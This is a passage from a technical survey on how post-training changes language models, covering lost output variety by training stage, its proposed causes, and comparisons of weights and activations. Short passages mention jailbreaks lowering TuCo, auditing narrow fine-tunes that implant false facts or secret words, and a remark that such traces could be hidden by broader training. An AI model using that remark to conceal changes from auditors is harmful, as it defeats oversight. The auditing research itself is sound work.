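Verbalized sampling applies the same idea to open-ended requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method in which the user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random using those probabilities. Jang and colleagues found no significant difference on the survey questions between this method and their own request for a distribution.

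Verbalized sampling may work because it asks for several answers at once, rather than because it asks for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all the answers at once, on simple questions with several answers. With up to 100 answers per question, the plain request covered 92.4% of the possible answers for Llama 8B and 92.8% for GPT-4o. Adding a request for probabilities to the same prompt gave 93.8% and 87.2%, and the original verbalized sampling prompt gave 89.3% and 77.6%. So the models could still produce most of these answers when simply asked for a list.

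However, asking a tuned model for a list can restore the range of its answers without restoring the base model's behaviour, so a list isn't a substitute for independent draws. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once, every model's numbers became more even overall, and some of the tuned 70B models came closer to an even spread than the base model did. But the tuned models most often produced a list with no repeats, which a random process would produce about once in 650 lists. The base models typically repeated a number three times, as a random process would.

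For creative writing, the recovery is less certain. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 models five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]." The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and raised the average effective rank of a model's responses from 17.4 to 28.9. Another language model sorted the responses by their main idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the responses that could be sorted fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of responses that didn't fit any single idea roughly doubled. Much of the extra variety may therefore be in the responses' wording rather than their ideas.

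Prompting can also make a base model's answers less varied. Yang and colleagues inserted words from a small tuned model into Llama-3-70B's answers, as Fei and colleagues had done with Llama-2. Most of the insertions came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor dropped soon afterwards. Evidently the base model can already produce the kind of low-variety continuations that tuned models produce.

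Further training restores more variety than prompting does, at least when there is a specific distribution to match. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that the best method without training removed only 19% of a small tuned model's sampling error. When told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. After one to three GPU-hours of training on distributions, that probability fell to 4.1%.

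Skobelev and colleagues took four models that had already been tuned and fine-tuned them further on people's survey answers. Three of them started with collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human answers, and with enough data all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied code than people did. Fine-tuning moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it. These results show that fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce a model's variety. But because the new training data also contained answers the models could learn, it remains unclear whether the tuned models still had the base model's old answers.

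For a more direct test, a researcher could sort one batch of the base model's responses into distinct ideas, then count how many of those ideas the tuned model produces across the ordinary prompt, a request for a list and a few rewordings. A second batch from the base model, as large as the tuned model's combined responses, shows how many to expect, since even the base model won't repeat all of its rarer ideas. If the tuned model covers about as many as the second batch, post-training made those ideas less likely without erasing them. If some never appear, they may be gone, or the researcher may not have found a prompt that brings them out.

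## Assigning the change to a training stage

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant measures the combined effect of every training stage between them. If developers applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn, any of the three could have caused a loss of variety, so the comparison can't show what DPO did.

### Comparing successive checkpoints

To assign the change to a training stage, a researcher needs checkpoints, the copies of the model that the developers saved at the end of each stage. The researcher samples every checkpoint on the same prompts with the same settings, computes the same score, and subtracts each checkpoint's score from the next one's. The changes in a variety score add up to the total change from the base model, but the KL divergences of separate stages do not add up to the total divergence. Using plain prompts, without the chat template, keeps the template's effect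 out of the change measured for the first stage.

The order of the stages matters because a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages left. Suppose two stages each halve a model's variety. The first removes 50% of the base model's variety, and the second removes only 25%. Reporting each loss as a share of the variety present at the start of that stage helps, since it gives 50% for both. Even then, a figure for DPO describes its effect only on the SFT model it started from. Measuring its effect on the base model requires training the base model directly with DPO.

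### Olmo 3 at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues followed this procedure with 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints of 7 billion parameters: the base model and 12 checkpoints trained from it. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, which it learned in SFT from text generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version answers directly, and its SFT examples came from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. Six RL-Zero versions skipped SFT and DPO.

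The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested questions, usually with 500 prompts each. Every model wrote 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The team scored the responses with distinct n-grams, mean embedding distance, entailment-based diversity and the Vendi score. They deleted the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the scores cover only final answers. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

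| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in SFT. Instruct lost much more than Think in DPO, partly because it had more left after SFT. But DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's remaining variety, about 37% compared with 11% for Think.

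Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, not from the base model, and it raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. The table therefore doesn't show what Instruct's examples would have done to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery partly reflects retraining a model whose variety had already collapsed.

The 93% for RL-Zero should also be interpreted cautiously, because a model that has barely changed will keep its variety. The RL-Zero versions were 50% to 61% accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One version, which trained longer on code, improved greatly on the programming problems in HumanEval, and its overall variety there stayed slightly above the base model's. However, its correct programs were less varied than the base model's, with a mean embedding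 distance of 0.071 compared with 0.123.

Post-training can appear to increase or reduce the variety of a model's output, depending on the score. On story prompts, the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, but the distinct n-gram score, which counts only word sequences, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models use varied wording for nearly the same content.

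Sampling settings explain little of the loss, since the base model's variety was only about 11% lower at these settings than at its recommended ones. Having only one training run per stage is a bigger limitation, because it is unknown how much small changes, such as Think's 4-point gain in RLVR, would vary with the random seed. The study shows that models trained with the same sequence of methods can lose variety at different stages. It doesn't show which difference in the data was responsible, because the two versions differed in both their SFT examples and their preference data.

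### Answering without written reasoning

Think's answers might resemble one another because it reasons before answering, rather than because of how training changed its weights. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer directly. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, but the mean embedding distance barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. They conclude that the loss of variety is in the weights, since suppressing the reasoning restores none of it.

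The study's own figures for summaries don't fit that conclusion. Without reasoning, the distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 for one set of news articles, compared with the base model's 0.279. Quality also fell. The news summaries beat the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning, but only 50% of the time without it. Some of the extra variety may just be bad summaries, but the study didn't separate good summaries from bad ones when scoring variety. The conclusion holds for mathematics but hasn't been shown for summarisation.

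*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) provides some independent support. It studied how often 20 models reuse the same character names and found that turning reasoning on or off made no difference.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

A program can check the answers to six of the tasks, so Karouzos and colleagues could compare variety among all the answers with variety among the correct ones. The table shows both for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column gives the fall in variety among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

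| Task | All answers: base → Instruct | Correct answers: base → Instruct | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
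| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all of the variety lost on HumanEval was among broken programs, whereas on IFEval, which tests instructions such as length limits, nearly all of it was among acceptable answers.

These shares are rough. The study's text gives a share of 38% for MBPP, well below what these averages imply. The correct-answer figures also have a selection problem, because each model's figure includes only prompts it solved at least twice. The base model solves fewer prompts, so its figure comes from prompts that are easier for it. Using only prompts that both models solve at least twice would be fairer.

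The narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. On MATH-Algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both about 49% accurate. The RL-Zero model had twice the variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

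### Why studies blame different stages

Researchers have at some point blamed every training stage for a loss of variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, by O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to measure the effect of each step, using models trained in a controlled setup. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as attributing losses in creative tasks to the reward step. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite later work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

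For reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* attributes the loss of diversity to SFT. As SFT went on, a single attempt became more likely to be correct, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct fell rapidly, and reinforcement learning didn't restore it. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity dropped at every step from base to SFT to DPO to RLVR in OLMo 2 7B, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Its diversity score reflects how surprising each further response is after the earlier ones. The researchers had registered the three comparisons in advance.

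These findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu and Karouzos and colleagues both used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In Karouzos and colleagues' results, the Instruct version was 8% below the base model after SFT and lost another 48 points in DPO, much as Liu found. The Think version lost 66 points in SFT and 13 in DPO. Someone with access to only one of these versions would have blamed the stage with the larger drop in that version.

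The studies also use different measures. When a model stops making mistakes, embedding distance usually falls, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds doesn't. Results depend on the task too, even within one model. On GSM8K, Instruct gained 21 points of variety in DPO and then lost 37 in RLVR, the reverse of its usual pattern.

### Annotators who prefer typical text

One proposed cause is the annotators who judge the responses. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that they systematically favour familiar text. Skobelev and colleagues, summarising the evidence, say that annotators tend to prefer the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. A reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would also learn this typicality bias, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it.

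As with the preference for lists, a weak KL penalty can amplify a slight bias. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, the one that is ten times as probable under the starting model wins 56% of comparisons. This is equivalent to adding 0.1 × ln p to the reward, where p is the answer's probability under the starting model. The ideal solution of preference tuning then raises each probability to the power 1 + 0.1/β and rescales the results.

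*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1. When β is 0.05, the power is 3, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of one third. As shown earlier, this temperature almost turns the toy base model into the tuned one, even though nobody in this example thinks A is a better answer than C.

### The objective itself

A second explanation for the loss of variety does not depend on bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the ideal solution to the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, is concentrated on a narrow range of outputs, so a model that optimises it perfectly will lose variety.

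They give two reasons. First, as with typicality bias, a weak penalty greatly amplifies small differences in reward. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the better answer's relative probability by about 22,000. Second, answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. If A and B are both correct in the toy example and C is wrong, weakening the penalty moves their probabilities towards 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The ratio of A to B stays at 5 to 3 throughout, so a rare correct answer doesn't become more common relative to other correct answers.

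The second reason doesn't explain why correct answers would become less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal solution approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. It argues that the further loss of variety arises because a real network can only approximate that target.

In one of Dymetman's examples, three of the five possible outputs are correct. One model is correct 93% of the time and spreads its answers almost as the filtered base model would. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Their KL divergences from the base are about 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the repetitive model scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064, a value well within the usual range.

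Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to maximising average reward and regard the KL penalty as only opposing it. In their simplified model, training raises an answer's score in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the toy example with A and B both correct, each has an advantage of 0.2. The product is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B, so A's score rises faster although the two answers are equally good. Both increases shrink as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward rises towards 1.

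The training method can also change the prediction. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, and finds that the correct solution with the highest initial probability comes to dominate. For DPO, it predicts that the probabilities of the preferred solutions become more equal. That would fit Instruct's gain on GSM8K, though one task is weak evidence.

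Experiments with modified rewards show that the training objective contributes to the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives. In the toy example, adding β × ln(0.50/0.30) to B's reward would make A and B equally likely. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often it appears among the current samples. Both changes produced more varied outputs without reducing quality. But GX-Chen and colleagues found that replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one is not enough to preserve variety, although researchers often expect it to be.

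### Narrow training data

SFT has no reward and usually no KL penalty, so neither explains Think's 62% loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think became narrower by imitating a narrow set of examples from its two teachers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also attributes loss of variety to imitating narrow examples, and finds that the problem gets worse in larger models. The paper's alternative to ordinary SFT reduced the loss by up to a factor of six.

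Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace similarities between models' stories to particular documents. They worded a request for a story in five ways and sent each version 1,000 times to each of four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse". About half of all the stories included a lighthouse.

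They then searched for these words in Olmo 3's training data, which is public. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 2.7 times in recent novels and 4.0 times in fiction from the pretraining data. Its rate in the post-training stories was 52.7, higher than in any of the human sources but far lower than in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share of stories containing them rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RLVR data.

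So the post-training data contained the stock words, but not often enough to explain how often models use them. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training also steers models away from the other stories, many of which contain copyrighted characters or adult content. For that alone to produce a rate of 88.3%, training would have to steer models away from about 96% of the post-training stories, which seems like a lot.

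The rising share doesn't show that DPO taught the words either. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each preference pair. If the rejected responses contained "Elias" just as often, the pairs wouldn't train the model to favour the name. They also sampled only one Olmo model, a finished Think model. Generating 1,000 stories from each saved checkpoint would show directly when the lighthouses appear.

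### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation leaves some stage or result unexplained. Typicality bias comes from annotators, or from models trained to imitate them, so it can't directly explain the 37 points that Instruct lost on GSM8K in RLVR, where a program checks the answers. A preference for text to which the base model assigns high probability can't easily explain "Elara", because the name occurs about once per million words in the pretraining fiction. SFT would first have had to make the name common enough for preference tuning to amplify.

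The data explanation is also incomplete. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the names that models used most, the stories concentrated on new names, whereas variety should have returned if the models had only picked up a few names. Similarly, GPT-4o began to favour another random number when it couldn't use 42. Models also seem to have a general tendency to favour the top answer, whatever its cause. But the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues showed that SFT doesn't have to create this tendency.

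A cleaner experiment would start several training runs from one base model. Half would use SFT examples from a single teacher and half would use examples from many teachers, with the same prompts and the same number of examples. Each resulting model would then go through DPO at each of two values of β, once with ordinary preference pairs and once with pairs whose two responses are equally probable under the base model. Repeating every run with a few random seeds would show how large a difference chance can produce. A gap between the single-teacher and many-teacher models after SFT would measure the effect of the number of teachers, a gap between the two kinds of pairs would measure typicality bias, and a gap between the two values of β would measure the effect of the penalty. This would be expensive with a 7-billion-parameter model, but a smaller model with a public training recipe would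 be enough.

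## Comparing weights and internal activations

Anyone who has the files of both models can compare their weights and activations as well as the text they produce. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a language model, and activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the input text as it processes that text. Post-training changes the weights directly, which in turn changes the activations.

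### Four measures of a change in the weights

Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's gives one difference per weight. There are four common ways to summarise them.

- The norm is the overall size of the difference. The usual version (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- The Fisher-weighted norm first multiplies each squared difference by the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in that weight.
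- The share of parameters changed counts the weights whose difference isn't zero, or exceeds some tolerance.
- The rank of the update is the number of independent directions in a matrix of differences. (A model stores most of its weights in matrices.)

The table shows two possible updates to a tiny matrix with four weights.

| | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the top row | 0.03, 0 | 0.025, 0.025 |
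| Changes in the bottom row | 0, 0.04 | 0.025, 0.025 |
| Norm | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share changed | 50% | 100% |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |

The norms are equal, but the update that changes fewer weights has the higher rank. This also happens in large models. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, restricts each update to a low rank but usually changes every entry of the matrices it is applied to. An update that changes every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and nothing else has full rank but alters only 0.02% of the entries.

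### Why the weights can move far while the function stays the same

Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each. The first layer multiplies its input by 2 and replaces any negative result with zero. The second multiplies by 3, so a positive input x comes out as 6x. If we multiply the first weight by ten and divide the second by ten, they become 20 and 0.3. The output stays the same for every input, but the norm of the difference between the old and new weights is 18.2, about five times the norm of the original weights.

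From there, raising the second weight from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the output, and the norm of that change is only 0.3.

Fisher weighting reduces this problem for small changes. But a full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, too many for a language model, so researchers usually keep one number per weight. This approximation doesn't account for a change in one weight cancelling a change in another. Fine-tuning is unlikely to rescale two layers so that the changes cancel exactly, though transformers do contain pairs of matrices that allow it. In practice, no particular value of the norm indicates a large change in behaviour.

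A difference of exactly zero is the exception, because two models with identical weights running on the same code are equivalent on every prompt. Comparing a finite number of outputs cannot establish this equivalence.

### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

The share of parameters changed has attracted the most attention, because of a result from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training, and counted two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and similar methods, left 68.5% to 96.0% unchanged in their main comparison. These changes were spread over nearly all the matrices, and their average rank was above 99% of the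 maximum in the four models they checked.

They then found that the share of weights that stayed the same depended more on whether the training text resembled what the model would already write than on the KL penalty or gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step. Removing both the penalty and clipping only lowered the share from 69.8% to 68.8%.

| Training | Text close to the model's own? | Weights unchanged |
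|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | No | 6–15% |
| DPO on unfamiliar text | No | About 7% |
| DPO after SFT, Tülu 3 8B | Yes | 81% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91% |
| The same, in repeated rounds | Yes | 69% |
| GRPO from a base model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes | 86% |

The token-replay studies did not establish whether SFT shifts more tokens because of the method or because its examples came from other models. In the table, SFT on the model's own answers has results similar to those of reinforcement learning, while DPO on unfamiliar text has results similar to those of SFT.

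### How rounding produces unchanged weights

Mukherjee and colleagues studied models stored in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. Their own DPO and PRIME runs (PRIME is a reinforcement learning method) used a learning rate of 0.0000005, and with the usual optimisers one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. A weight of 0.02 would therefore need about 120 steps in the same direction to get halfway to the next value and round to it. If the software rounds after every step, the weight never moves. If it keeps a more precise copy during training and rounds only when saving, the weight moves, but the saved file doesn't show changes smaller than that.

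Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this explanation by repeating their training in float32, which keeps about seven significant digits. The resulting models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. They also found full-rank updates for every training method they tried, so rank doesn't distinguish reinforcement learning from SFT either.

Reinforcement learning therefore changes most of a model's weights, but by too little to show up in bfloat16. The strong form of the claim, that it leaves most of the model untouched, is false.

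Some of the other evidence for a special subnetwork also looks weaker. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a training run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. But bfloat16 values are closer together near zero, so small weights change more easily in any run, which would produce some overlap by itself. The team also retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed in ordinary training. Between 90% and 94% of the final weights matched those from ordinary training, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. The paper doesn't report how many of the starting model's weights were already that close to their final values, and the result is hard to judge without that number.

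Rounding alone can't explain why SFT changes about 90% of the stored weights and reinforcement learning often changes 20%, so the SFT updates must usually be larger relative to the weights. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning trains on text more familiar to the model. Shenfeld and colleagues independently found that training a model on its own outputs changes it less, as measured by KL divergence, for the same accuracy. But the public checkpoints also differ in learning rate and number of steps, and a higher learning rate would push more weights past the rounding threshold regardless of the text.

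The tolerance also affects the result. Tightening it from 0.00001 to 0.00000001 lowered the share of weights counted as unchanged from 89% to 59% in one Mistral model, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in a DeepSeek model. A sparsity figure therefore means little unless the number format and tolerance are reported with it. If developers release only bfloat16 weights, nobody else can recover the smaller changes lost to rounding.

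### TuCo: splitting a response into two contributions

Comparing weights gives one result for the whole model, whereas comparing activations can show how much the tuning matters on a particular prompt. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token has a hidden state, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer uses these states to compute an update, which it adds to them, and the last token's final state determines the probabilities for the next token.

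The simplest comparison runs one text through both models and measures the distance between their final states. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, follow the computation through every layer instead:

1. Apply the base model's version of the layer to the tuned model's current state. The result is the pretraining component.
2. Apply the tuned model's version to the same state and subtract the pretraining component. The remainder is the fine-tuning component.
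3. Add both components to the state and go on to the next layer.

At the end, P is the sum of all the pretraining components at the prompt's last token, and F is the sum of all the fine-tuning components there. The tuning contribution is:

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

The bars mean adding up the absolute values. A TuCo of 0.08 attributes 8% of what the layers added to fine-tuning.

The measure comes from a theorem. Let β be the largest value that a similar ratio, computed over all the prompt's tokens, reaches as the sums build up from layer to layer. Then:

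distance between the two final states ≤ L × M × (1 + K)ᴸ × β / (1 − β)

Here L is the number of layers, M is the largest output that a base layer can produce, and K is an upper bound on how much a base layer can magnify a change in its input. The theorem guarantees that the final states converge as β approaches zero. The numerical bound is too loose to be useful for real models because with 32 layers and a K of 1, the factor (1 + K)ᴸ is already about 4.3 billion.

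TuCo also differs from β because it uses only the totals after the last layer. This makes the shares for pretraining and fine-tuning add up to 100%, but it also lets changes in different layers cancel. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 1. The base model's first layer adds 2 and its second doubles the result, giving 6. The tuned model's first layer adds 3, and its second doubles the result and subtracts 1, giving 7. The fine-tuning components are +1 and −1, which sum to zero, so TuCo is zero even though the final states differ.

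In this example, the base model's second layer also adds 4 to the tuned model's state but would have added only 3 to its own. The extra 1 exists only because of fine-tuning, yet TuCo counts it as pretraining. "Contribution" therefore depends on how TuCo divides the sum, and shouldn't be read as the total effect of tuning.

Despite those reservations, the fine-tuning component does influence behaviour. When Nuti and colleagues made it 25% larger throughout Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. TuCo also varies between prompts in plausible ways. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a random fragment of web text at least 89% of the time. For Llama 2 13B, TuCo was highest for harmful requests in English and lowest for the same requests in Swahili and Malayalam, languages in which the model presumably had little post-training.

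Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. TuCo was usually lower when they succeeded. This relationship was clear for Llama 2 and weaker for Vicuna 13B, but Llama 3 8B complied too rarely for the relationship to be tested.

The distance between final states can even move in the opposite direction from TuCo. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with increasing numbers of refusal examples, followed by a harmless question. As the number of examples grew, the two models' final states at first became more alike while TuCo rose, so an output measure would have missed the tuned layers' growing contribution.

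### Dictionaries of features

TuCo measures how much tuning adds to a hidden state but not what it adds. The individual numbers in a state are rarely interpretable on their own, so researchers use dictionary methods. They train a small network to rebuild each state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable features of the text.

A crosscoder learns one such dictionary from both models at once, with a version of each entry for each model. If the base model's version of an entry is close to zero, the entry may represent something that post-training added. Other methods start with a dictionary for the base model, retrain it on the tuned model, and track how its entries change. Still others train a dictionary on the differences between the two models' states.

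According to *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), crosscoder studies suggest that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at the tokens of the chat template, which would fit the template's large effect on outputs. But a crosscoder's dictionary is itself a trained approximation, and early crosscoders had methodological flaws that later versions corrected. An entry that seems to exist only in the tuned model therefore needs further testing, for example by checking whether strengthening it changes the text the model generates.

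### Narrow fine-tunes leave traces on unrelated text

A much simpler calculation is enough for models trained on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 such models, fine-tuned from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most were trained on invented documents that taught them false facts. The others were trained to give bad advice, play a word-guessing game with a secret word, or express a preference for cats.

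The team ran 10,000 ordinary text samples through each fine-tuned model and its base model, took the difference between their hidden states in the middle layer, and averaged it across samples at each of the first five tokens. Averaging over unrelated samples removes most of what depends on the text of each sample and leaves a constant shift. To interpret the shift, the team inserted it into the model's hidden states during a token-repetition prompt and looked at which words became likely. They also added it to the model's hidden states during ordinary conversations.

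One Qwen2.5 7B model had learned a preference for cats from number sequences that never mentioned them. Its shift made words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" likely. When the team strengthened the shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's answer included a cat-themed coffee. The shift in a model trained on risky financial advice made words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments" likely.

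To measure how informative these traces were, the team gave them to a GPT-5 agent that had to work out what each model had been trained on. It identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well. The second ratio is so large mostly because the chat-only agents almost never found the details. Still, the traces help where output comparisons are weakest, because the agent didn't have to guess which prompts would bring out the change.

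The result probably doesn't carry over to ordinary post-training. Removing the shift made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, which suggests overfitting to material on a single subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended lesson less well. Post-training for an assistant covers thousands of subjects, so there may be no single topic to detect. The paper warns against using narrow fine-tunes as stand-ins for chat tuning. A developer could also hide such a trace, deliberately or not, by training on a broader mixture.

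### A change in what a model represents or in how it answers

When a tuned model answers a question better than its base model, post-training may have given it new information or taught it to use information it already had. Output measures can't separate these two possibilities. Laubrock tries to distinguish them using six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions.

In one test, the model judges whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Laubrock trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and compared it with the model's own probabilities for "True" and "False". The scores below are in d′, a measure of how well true and false statements separate. Zero is chance, 4.54 is the maximum here, and a negative score means the model tends to rank false statements as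 truer than true ones.

| Model | Probe: base → final | Answers: base | Answers: after SFT | Answers: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

The probe shows that the hidden states of the Apertus base model already separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, although the model's answers alone would suggest that it learned to understand negation during SFT.

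A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, so Laubrock also swapped hidden states between checkpoints. In one test, the Apertus base model received the SFT model's states halfway through the network, at the few tokens after the statement. This completely repaired its answers. Swapping the states at the statement's own tokens had no effect. These results are consistent with SFT changing how the model answers but not how it represents the statement.

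In OLMo 2, by contrast, swapping only the statement's tokens at layer 12 of 32 transferred 82% of the improvement, so SFT had changed how the model represents a negated statement. Evidently, either kind of change can produce the same gain in output.

Post-training can also make a model's answers worse while the information remains in its hidden states. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes on the hidden states separated the two well, but the models' answers were often near chance or reversed, and d′ for the answers fell by a further 0.34 on average after post-training (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Simple word counts did about as well as the probes, so the hidden states needn't contain any deep knowledge of authorship.

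An experiment with OLMo 2 shows how easily training can redirect such answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Adding the judgments raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on separate newspaper texts but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on chat messages, where the clues that identify AI-written news indicate the opposite. The results of probes on the texts' own tokens barely changed. Someone who measured only accuracy on chat messages might have concluded that the model had lost knowledge.

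The work has one author, and copyright and privacy prevent others from checking the German texts. The negation test is stronger evidence because it uses public data, but the state-swapping part covers only four models, and the base versions of two of them seldom answered "True" or "False".

### Access and cost

All of these methods need the weights of both models, so for a closed model only its developer can use them.

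| Comparison | Also needs | Computation | What it adds to output measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | Nothing | One pass through the files | Proof that two models are identical; which matrices changed |
| TuCo | Prompts | About two forward passes per prompt | Where tuning acts strongly or weakly inside the model |
| Average activation difference | Unrelated text | 50,000 tokens per model | The subject of a narrow fine-tune, without the right prompt |
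| Feature dictionary | A large collection of text | Training another network | Candidates for features that tuning added |
| Probes and state swapping | Examples with known answers | Small classifiers and many forward passes | Information missing from the answers; where the change takes effect |

Access is the main obstacle, since most of the comparisons need little computation. An average activation difference uses 50,000 tokens, which the models only have to read, while the earlier sampling plan uses up to 6.4 million. State swapping takes longer. Laubrock's search over 12 layers, five sets of positions and both directions took 120 runs through the statements for each pair of models.

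The methods that need little compute are worth running before an output comparison because they can help researchers choose better prompts. If the average activation difference yields words like "stocks" and "investments", the researcher knows to include questions about money. Measuring how often the model gives reckless advice still requires examining its answers.

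## Checking which measure predicts a change in behaviour

Behavioural measures score what a model does. Common ones are accuracy on a benchmark, the refusal rate (how often the model declines a request), the sycophancy rate (how often it agrees with a user who is wrong) and the answers to a fixed list of questions. A researcher computes the same score for the base model and the fine-tuned model, then takes the difference.

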